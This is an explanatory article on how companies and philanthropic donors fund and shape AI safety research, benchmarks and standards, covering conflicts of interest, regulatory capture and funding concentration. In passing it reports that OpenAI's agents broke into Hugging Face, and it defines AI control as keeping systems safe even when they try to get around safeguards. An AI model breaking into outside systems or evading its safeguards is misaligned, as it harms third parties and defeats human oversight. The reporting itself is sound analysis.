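# Funding and Corporate Control of AI Safety Research, Benchmarks and Standards

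## Research, benchmarks and standards, and what it means to control them

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. The companies that build the most capable systems fund much of it, as do donors whose wealth often depends on those companies. The companies also decide who may examine their models, own or finance some of the tests used to compare models, and send staff to the committees that write technical standards. Critics see a very large conflict of interest. Others reply that hardly anyone else has the money, the models or the knowledge to do this work.

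AI safety research has no agreed boundary. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, which would include bias, privacy and surveillance as well as catastrophes. They also show that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this narrower use to philosophical writing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) and to the influence of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks the most good per dollar. The published work is broader than this history suggests. The peer-reviewed papers surveyed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cover many kinds of risk across the whole life of an AI system.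 Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study their internal workings, filter harmful material out of training data, and look for ways to supervise systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, experts may try to provoke bad behaviour, or researchers may watch real people use the system. A benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so that different models' scores can be compared. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government institutes, treats automated tests, in which software grades the answers, as only one part of a much wider field. High benchmark scores can also mislead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical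 study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in more than 300,000 real interactions.

A technical standard is a document, usually written by a committee in a standards body, that specifies how to build, test or manage something. It binds nobody on its own, but it gains force when buyers insist on it, courts treat it as a measure of reasonable care, or legislators write it into law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of California's building rules, which require each step of a household staircase to rise at most 7.5 inches and be at least 10 inches deep.

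The main actors are these:

- Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models.
- Philanthropic funders, some of them with roots in effective altruism, pay for research and for independent organisations.
- Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR in California, test models and review developers' safety claims from outside.
- Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, run tests of their own and publish guidance.
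- Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring experts together to agree on technical documents.
- Academic critics study the industry's influence on research and policy, and sometimes work under the same funding pressures themselves.

### From a suspicion to a legal duty

Rules that threaten an industry's profits tend to come only after evidence of harm. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. Somebody notices or theorises about a harm, researchers establish that the product causes it, and others then propose remedies and gather evidence that these are practical and affordable. Industry can intervene at each step, and so can others, as the following invented case illustrates.

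Suppose a pharmacist notices that three customers have stopped taking their blood thinners, and that all three had spent weeks discussing their health with the same AI assistant. Three cases don't prove that the assistant was responsible, but the company behind it stores millions of conversations that its staff could search for the same pattern. The company decides whether to search. If staff find a problem, managers can publish it, fix it without telling anyone, or do nothing. The pharmacist can go to a journalist or a health authority, but has only the three anecdotes as evidence.

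A university team that takes up the question needs money, so funders have a say in what it studies. A foundation may care more about other risks. A company may prefer to pay for research into why patients distrust doctors, which is a real question but draws attention away from the product. The team also needs data. If the company will not release conversations, the researchers can ask half of a group of patients to stop using the assistant for three weeks. But a habit that took months to form may not reverse in that time, a weakness that Bak-Coleman and colleagues find in short experiments on social media. The team may then report, in good faith, that it saw no effect.

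If the team does find an effect, someone can turn the finding into a benchmark of five hundred scripted conversations in which a simulated patient begins to doubt a prescription. The assistant fails if it encourages the patient to stop taking the medication without mentioning a doctor. The designers must choose whether each conversation lasts five turns or fifty. If the harm appears only in long conversations, that choice largely determines the result, and whoever pays the designers may have a preference. The company can train its next model on similar scripts until the model passes. It can also run the test privately before a release and then decide whether to publish the score.

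Next, a standards committee writes that developers of assistants that discuss health should run such a test. Company engineers, academics, officials and patient groups can all argue over the draft, if they have the time. Changing "shall" to "should", or fifty turns to ten, takes a minute, and few people outside the committee will notice. Outsiders sometimes get a formal chance to comment. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited anyone to comment within 60 days on draft voluntary guidelines for benchmark testing. The guidelines reflect NIST's experience of working with leading American AI organisations. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), dated the last day of the comment period, presents researchers' own findings on the reliability of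 AI agents.

Finally, a legislature makes the test compulsory. Lobbyists and patient groups try to influence the wording, and after the vote the regulator decides how hard to enforce it. Bommasani and colleagues describe this stage for two older products. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and American carmakers resisted a federal requirement until it came in 1968. Cigarettes got their first compulsory warning, a single line, in 1966, more than a decade after strong evidence of harm. The tobacco companies had lobbied for exactly that, against stronger proposals such as a South Dakota bill that called for a skull and crossbones. An industry that fails to prevent a requirement can therefore still decide much of what it contains.

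Real cases often don't follow this order, and courts may act before legislators do. For some of the risks that most worry safety researchers, such as an AI system that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, policymakers cannot wait until victims can be counted. Bommasani and colleagues argue that they should accept modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence in such cases, since nobody needed to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. That seems right, but when tests on a model must serve as the evidence, as health records did for cigarettes, much of that evidence is under the control of whoever holds the model.

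### Paying, granting access, employing and defining terms

In the invented case, people skewed the outcome in four ways. Distinguishing them helps because a remedy for one may not fix another.

Funders influence research mainly by choosing what and whom to fund. Even a funder who never edits a manuscript decides which questions have a budget and which researchers have a job next year.

Even a well-funded team cannot proceed if the developer denies it access to the model or the records of its use. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. They put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so an outside group cannot easily build its own copy to check a result.

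Employers have the most direct control over researchers. They assign the work and can refuse permission to publish it, and a non-disclosure agreement may keep employees from speaking for some time after they leave. When companies that sell AI hire researchers, fewer people who understand the technology remain outside those companies.

Control over terms is harder to notice. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines alignment as a model's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. A company could therefore truthfully report that a model has become better aligned when it has become more obedient to the company. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the field's boundaries matter too, because they affect who counts as an expert and who gets a place in political discussions.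 This is one reason the words "safety" and "alignment" are so disputed.

A frontier company can do all four of these. A foundation can fund and employ researchers and spread a vocabulary, but it cannot grant access to someone else's model. Governments can do what foundations do and can also compel access by law, although most AI risk management still relies on voluntary commitments.

### Influence, conflicts of interest and capture

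Influence is any effect that one party has on what another studies, concludes or decides. Corruption is narrower and means betraying a duty in return for a private benefit, as when an official takes a bribe. Nothing in the story of the pharmacist required corruption. The engineer who argued for ten turns may sincerely have thought that fifty would waste computing time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that real industries, too, often shape research without fraud. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example of open influence. It lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its industry reviewers, alongside many civil society groups, so readers can see that the companies had a way to influence the text. The independent writers kept full discretion over it.

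The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) distinguishes a primary interest, such as the integrity of research, from a secondary one, such as money, promotion or favours to friends. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one. A researcher with shares in an AI company therefore has a conflict of interest even if the shares have not affected their judgement, and saying so does not show that the research is wrong or the researcher dishonest.

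People told that they have a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge their work instead of their finances. The National Academies' committee gives two answers. First, most people who rely on a professional decision cannot judge its quality, and those who can may be able to do so only after the harm is done. Second, motives are no easier to inspect, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Both answers apply fairly well to AI, since few readers of a safety evaluation can rerun it. The definition of a conflict also covers more than the companies. A nonprofit evaluator that needs a company's goodwill for its next test has a secondary interest, and so does a critic whose reputation depends on finding fault.

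In *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call industry participation an important part of policymaking and count it as regulatory capture only when industry co-opts regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. By this definition, a meeting between a company and a minister is not capture in itself. The outcome must also have served the industry at the public's expense, and the industry must have helped to bring it about. People who disagree about the public interest will disagree about whether the first condition is met. Of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, 15 named agenda-setting (steering which problems officials take up) as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named academic capture. These are informed opinions about the channels, not measurements of how much policy changed.

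Capture can happen among people with good intentions. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that in technology these are often the dominant companies. Analysts at R Street, a free-market think tank, add the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists want to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and bootleggers support the ban because they would profit from it. By analogy, sincere safety advocates could help pass rules that suit large AI companies.

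Other writers use "capture" more broadly. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, list 27 mechanisms, among them lobbying, bribery, research funding and standard setting by industry consortia, and identify 249 instances in 100 news articles. The list is useful for deciding where to look, but the count needs more care. Two people coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Many of the instances are also cases of companies disregarding existing law, and breaking a privacy law, for example, does not in itself steer the regulator. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not try to quantify how much capture occurs.

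### The comparison with tobacco, drugs and oil

Critics of AI companies compare them to tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil companies because these are the industries outsiders know most about. Tobacco and oil companies left internal records. *INDRA* (2026) presents a search tool for industry archives in which a single query, for the Tobacco Institute's in-house "College of Tobacco Knowledge", returns 2,936 documents. Historians know from such records that cigarette makers confirmed the dangers of smoking in private while casting doubt on them in public, and that Exxon's scientists forecast global warming well while the company called such forecasts uncertain. The best measurements of the link between sponsorship and favourable results come from medicine. None of this shows that AI companies behave the same way. Bommasani and colleagues, who use both tobacco and oil as case studies, say they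 do not assume the same motives, and they note that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

AI also differs in who holds the evidence. In 1954 the American Cancer Society could report a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers without asking a tobacco company for anything. AI companies hold the models, the records of how people use them, and most of the expertise. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology companies' position to a world where only the oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private. Models that anyone can download ease the problem somewhat, since outsiders can test them freely, but they come without records of the conversations people have had with them.

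## Who pays for AI safety research

Of the companies, philanthropists and governments that pay for AI safety research, only the philanthropists disclose enough for anyone to attempt a total.

### Companies and governments

Companies mostly don't disclose what their internal safety teams cost, and it isn't obvious what they should count. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists research on safety and on interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) among the activities the company keeps in-house because they have commercial value as well as public benefit. An engineer who stops a model from inventing legal citations makes it both less harmful and easier to sell. One company could count her salary as safety spending and another as product development, so even published figures might not be comparable.

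The money companies give to outside research is easier to trace. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small grantmaking platform, lists several examples as of 1 November. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised five years of computing power, "valued at $250 million", for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The computing power would be valuable to a laboratory but couldn't pay salaries. Mercor, which runs a platform of human experts, has committed $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier companies, set up a fund of at least $10 million in October 2023. It announced its latest grantees in December 2025 and appears to be winding the fund down.

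Some company money passes through public bodies. The backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several foundations. The project does not publish how much each contributed. Governments also make their own grants. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million for a one-year project on topics such as interpretability and control.

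### What philanthropists give

Manifund's digest is the most detailed public list of philanthropic funders. Manifund lists itself near the bottom and labels many of the numbers as guesses. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Planned allocation to catastrophic risks |
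| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page that Longview later removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Stated maximum for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100m | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grants expected from its main round |
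| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | about $7m | $33m | Mostly projections |

The 2025 column adds up to about $570 million, 72 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much, with 54 per cent from Coefficient. Both sums are rough, because some funders give to one another and the list counts that money twice, and because most of the 2026 figures are plans. Manifund's separate database of AI safety grants records $3.5 billion from 2007 through this year.

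### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away their fortune. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, an organisation that looks for unusually cost-effective charities. Coefficient's staff still find and investigate grants, and Good Ventures still pays for most of them. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts the total so far at $7 billion across all causes.

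Estimates of how much of this goes to AI safety differ. Manifund counts $409 million for 2025 by adding public lists of AI grants ($324 million) and grants for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field.

The $1 billion figure for 2026 is less certain. By 1 November the same two lists showed only $287 million for the year, but they omit some large grants. These include a grant announced in July of up to $160 million to the organisation Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. They bring the known total to about $527 million, which may rise because Coefficient often adds grants to its lists late. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion to all its causes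 in 2026, and according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, about half of that will go to charities that GiveWell recommends. The other half also has to fund work on farm animals and other causes, so AI safety will probably get somewhat less than $1 billion.

In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies AI control, meaning ways to keep a system safe even if it tries to get around its safeguards. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI called in Redwood and METR to investigate. According to TNW, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood could do this at short notice because a donor had already paid for its staff.

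In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to act on its view that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and by 2025 it was trying to catch up. Meanwhile a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had supported some of that research. Coefficient also says that Good Ventures turns down some opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and may be a poor fit for certain conservative groups working on AI policy.

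Moskovitz's influence also reaches beyond Coefficient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to rely on one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him and paid for $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended in its main round. He also helps fund Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which part-time evaluators advise several donors. A researcher with grants from all three bodies could seem to have broad support while relying heavily on one family.

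### From a share price to a grant

Moskovitz and Tuna made most of their money from Facebook, but much of the next wave of philanthropy will come from AI companies. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors paid $83 a share, or about $93.5 billion in total before costs (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had not yet listed when *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) described both companies' plans in October.

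Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic early and pledged 1,000 shares to charity. The company matches the pledges of its longer-serving employees three to one, so charity stands to receive 4,000 shares, worth $332,000 at the offer price. If the price rises by half, they will be worth $498,000. For some months she can't sell or give away most of her shares. After that she may move them into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that holds the money until the donor recommends where to send it. These accounts have no annual minimum payout, so the money may stay there for years. Eventually she asks a philanthropic adviser, who suggests a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models. If the nonprofit's rules let it accept the money, the rise in Anthropic's share price will have helped pay for those tests.

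About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching scheme. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more at $95 a share.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised far more, 80 per cent of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that at $112 billion at the offer price. But Canelakes found that Anthropic, in its filing with the US securities regulator, calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

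Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5 per cent of the total, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, so each dollar added to the share price increases the fund's value by about $847 million. Anthropic's board may also add another 2 per cent of the company each time its value climbs by half above a set baseline. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic keeps control of it. It is unclear how much the fund will do for outside safety research. Anthropic's example of the fund's work is AI's effect on jobs, and the company says that most of its safety work will stay in-house.

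At OpenAI, by contrast, a charity controls the company. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake that Olson put at about $130 billion. One of the foundation's programmes covers the safety of AI models, biological and cyber threats, and the effects of AI on young people. The programme's head, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded OpenAI. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, but Manifund notes that it had not published a list of them by November. Anyone who used such a grant to examine OpenAI's models would be taking money from the body that appoints OpenAI's directors.

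These sums are far larger than the field's current funding. TechCrunch valued the staff pledges, the company's match and the Public Benefit Fund together at about $156 billion on the day of Anthropic's listing. Canelakes repeated the calculation two trading days later, after the share price had dropped to $87.64, and got $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026. But nobody knows how much of the money will go to safety. Pollard reports that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare are hoping for some of it. If safety groups got one per cent of the lower figure, they would receive $1.4 billion.

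TNW concludes that if AI shares crash, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink just as the reasons for checking them grow stronger. This is mostly a future danger, since most current grants still come from Facebook money. Rising prices create a subtler problem. The engineer in the example may sincerely want Anthropic to face tough scrutiny, but she has a conflict of interest as the National Academies define it, because a report that cut the share price by a tenth would also cut what she has left to give away by a tenth.

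### Attempts to cut the tie

Moskovitz and Tuna had this conflict themselves, as early investors in Anthropic. According to a New York Times report excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), they moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The stake would now be worth billions. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether Good Ventures holds the shares or whether the proceeds will go to safety research. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer gain personally from the stake, but the nonprofit that holds it will have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

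Moskovitz, who has invested in Anthropic, told the newspaper that the company and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". One statement is weak evidence about hundreds of grants, but it does count against the idea that a stake in a company always makes a donor loyal to it.

Coefficient has dealt more thoroughly with the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. In October 2026 it announced that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in them. The equity goes to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, so Coefficient can fund policy work that hurts one of these companies without losing money itself. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The policy does not settle what happens to the older Anthropic shares, because their holder remains secret.

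Other organisations refuse the money from the start. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, refuses contributions from major AI companies and their employees. METR told the AI news publication Transformer, for its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it turns down money from AI companies and their executives. Transformer discloses in the article that its own main funder is Coefficient, so even journalists who cover this subject may depend on the donors they write about.

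Giving away shares does not remove personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it lacks the personal stakes others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. These relationships, like the shares, are relevant to judging Coefficient's criticism or support of Anthropic, which may still be perfectly fair.

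### What happens when one buyer dominates

A funder with more than half the philanthropic money for AI safety research has some of the power of a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market. In a field with twenty equal funders, a researcher rejected by one can try the other nineteen, but if one funder has most of the money, its refusal may end the project. Researchers know this and adjust their proposals. A doctoral student who suspects that the main funder prefers work on AI control will write a proposal about AI control, and her original idea will never appear in records of rejected applications. This makes the effect hard to measure, even for a funder who wants to.

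Manifund reports that Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new safety organisations, and listed the initiatives it would like to fund. Grants start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. Coefficient also supports courses and mentoring programmes for new researchers, and advises more than twenty other wealthy donors on AI safety. Its judgement can therefore influence which organisations exist, who works there and where other donors' money goes. Its staff may judge well, but few others have the money to correct any mistakes they make, as Coefficient's slowness over technical research shows.

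Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer reports the accusation but gives no evidence of this motive. Coefficient may have had a more ordinary reason, such as believing the campaign would not work, and outsiders cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

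Grantees have their own reasons to want several funders. A group that lobbies in Brussels is more credible if it has European donors, and many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half their money to come from any one source. If such a group caps Good Ventures' share of its funding at half, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures, so a small donor can have twice the expected effect. Under the same cap, a group without other donors must turn down money it could have used.

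The field has some alternative funders. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which a frontier company would be unlikely to choose. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. But small funders have preferences too. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the unpaid part of a grant recommendation after the recipient made public statements that the fund considered contrary to its values. Any funder may do this, and the recipient's prospects then depend on how many other funders remain.

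New donors won't necessarily bring new ideas. Transformer points out that many of the people who monitor Anthropic from outside share a worldview with its employees, in part because effective altruism influenced both groups. If those employees give billions to the same nonprofits, on the advice of the same experts, the number of donors could rise a hundredfold without widening the range of research.

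### The collapse of FTX

Many safety groups learned the risk of relying on one fortune in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's most prominent donors, had built his wealth on FTX, and the company's charitable foundation made grants through its Future Fund. Nonprofits lost promised grants that they had planned around. Some that had already received money faced demands to return it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments for its creditors.

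A crash in AI shares would repeat only part of this. Transformer cites Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, who argues that Anthropic's employees earned their equity legitimately and that nobody would claw back their donations, even if the whole industry failed. A nonprofit could keep the money it had already received but still lose next year's budget. An organisation that hires staff because of a pledge needs the pledge to hold its value until the donor pays it, and Anthropic's founders may not be able to sell most of their shares before late 2027.

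Berger responds to these worries by arguing that without philanthropy the field would be much smaller or would not exist. Asked whether organisations such as Redwood would exist without it, he told Smith that they "clearly would not". He argued that governments move slowly and their AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, while companies should not regulate themselves. He has an interest in saying so, but the figures mostly support him. The Frontier Model Forum's fund, the industry's main joint effort, has distributed around $10 million since 2023, and Coefficient gave Redwood alone more than three times as much in a single grant. Universities and public agencies might have done more if philanthropists had done less, though there is little sign that they were about to. A critic can accept all this and still object to the concentration of funding, because the field would benefit from a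 second major funder.

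## How funding can change findings without dictating them

Companies and donors can change what a field concludes even when every published study is honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how technology companies do this, mostly using cases from social media. Their examples show that these practices happen, but the paper doesn't measure how often.

### Six ways to tilt the evidence

The simplest way for a company to change findings is to suppress its own research. Four employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that Meta had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said the company had deleted and edited evidence, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, such as data on children using the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would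 have been to protect minors' privacy. If the lawyers did give that advice, it may have mattered more than the deletions, because employees can't leak data the company never collected.

A company can also publish selectively. After hate speech surged during the protests of 2020, Facebook banned several important accounts at once. In 2023 its employees reported a large drop in hate speech following the bans. Hate speech also declined on other platforms at the time, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a measure that failed. They suspect the company had tried other measures, but outsiders can't check.

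Researchers can choose a design that makes one answer more likely. Many use a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, they accept results with p-values below 0.05. When Meta's researchers studied whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted p-values below 0.1. A joint team of academics and Meta staff used a stricter rule to look for harm to the 2020 US election. They found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Because they had tested many outcomes, they applied a correction that raised the p-value to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. Both values are below the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study.

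The correction is good practice, since anyone who tests twenty outcomes will probably find an effect by chance. The two studies were also more than ten years apart, so the difference in rules doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide a harm. But someone who reads only the conclusions will think the benefits are better established than the harms, partly because of the statistical threshold the researchers chose. Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the election research, and the papers did not disclose these measures when they came out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution.

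Selective funding means paying outside researchers whose approach already suits the funder. Makers of heart drugs did this in the 1980s, and the next part describes the terrible results.

Companies can also fund good research on causes of harm other than their products. Coca-Cola funded studies of exercise and weight, in part through the Global Energy Balance Network, which presented itself as a nonprofit for obesity research. Exercise does affect health, and the scientists who criticised the campaign didn't accuse anyone of fraud. In *Industrial Distraction*, Freeborn and O'Connor use a small probability model to show how such research can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Suppose she gives heavy consumption of sugary drinks an 80 per cent chance of making a population more obese, inactivity the same chance, and the two together 90 per cent. Accurate new studies then persuade her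 to raise the figure for inactivity alone to 90 per cent and the figure for both together to 95. If her overall estimate of how likely obesity is stays the same, her figure for drinks alone must fall, in this case to 50 per cent, even though she has learned nothing new about sugar. A reader who let her overall estimate rise could go on blaming the drinks as much as before. In technology, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a Facebook study that attributed political polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm.

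Finally, a company can obstruct independent work. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete all the data they had obtained from it or pay $42,000 a month. Data that a company shares willingly can also be late or incomplete. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that the omission was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check Facebook's against.

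### Industrial selection

Most heart attacks follow an arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat, so many doctors once hoped that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would prevent heart attacks. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how the drug companies chose which researchers to fund. Bernard Lown's cautious group at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years to find out. The companies funded Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth chaired a conference, convened by the manufacturers, on how the American drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. His measure gradually became the default, even among researchers without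 industry money. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth held the same views before he took the companies' money as after. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies biased the field by choosing among honest people, and they built a computer simulation to test whether this could work when money has no effect at all on anyone's judgement. It runs as follows:

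1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. No treatment is really better, with a success rate of 50 per cent against 45 for the drug. Each researcher tests whichever option currently looks better to them, then updates their beliefs correctly on their own results and those of their colleagues.
2. Their methods differ. One may count a steady heartbeat as a success where another counts only survival, so the drug's apparent success rate varies from researcher to researcher around the true 45 per cent.
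3. A company funds every researcher whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, it funds anyone whose method gives the drug more than 48 per cent.
4. Funded researchers run more trials. Without funding, a researcher runs between 50 and 100 in each round, and the company pays for 20 more, or 100 more in another version.
5. Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives, who learns a method from one of the others. The chance of learning it from a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all the trials, so the most productive train the most successors.

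Even modest funding made the group much less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. If all the researchers used the same method, the company had nothing to select between and the effect disappeared.

Holman and Bruner then added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. This made the bias worse, because the company's money had already made the researchers it favoured more productive. The agency helped only when it ignored the trials the company had paid for. A new grantmaker in AI safety that funds whoever has published the most may repeat the choices of earlier funders.

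Suppose that a harm is real and that a hundred labs each publish one study of it. Fifty use a method that detects the harm 80 per cent of the time, and fifty use one that detects it 30 per cent of the time. On average, 40 studies from the first group and 15 from the second report the harm, or 55 per cent in all. A funder then triples the second group's output to 150 studies, of which 45 report the harm. Now only 85 of 200 studies, or 42.5 per cent, report it. Most of the literature finds no harm, although no one has altered or falsified a result. The second group also produces three quarters of the studies, so under Holman and Bruner's rule three out of four newcomers will learn the weaker method.

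An essay on idealised models in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats the simulation as a counterexample to the belief that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. That seems the right reading, though a counterexample can refute a general claim without showing how often selection happens. The simulated company also knows exactly how each method errs, whereas a real one has to guess from earlier papers. And the real history involved more than selection, since anyone who saw Winkle lose his contracts could draw conclusions about what to publish.

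Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 social media papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had such a tie, and the top tenth accounted for 79 per cent of the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had ties, and 34 per cent of the academic editors had them too. Papers with ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation but scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms.

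These findings are consistent with industrial selection, but they could also arise because companies approach people who are already prominent, or because some topics need company data more than others. The researchers say they cannot definitively show that funding redirected attention from products to users. They also define a tie broadly, since writing one paper with a company employee can be enough.

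### Selective sharing

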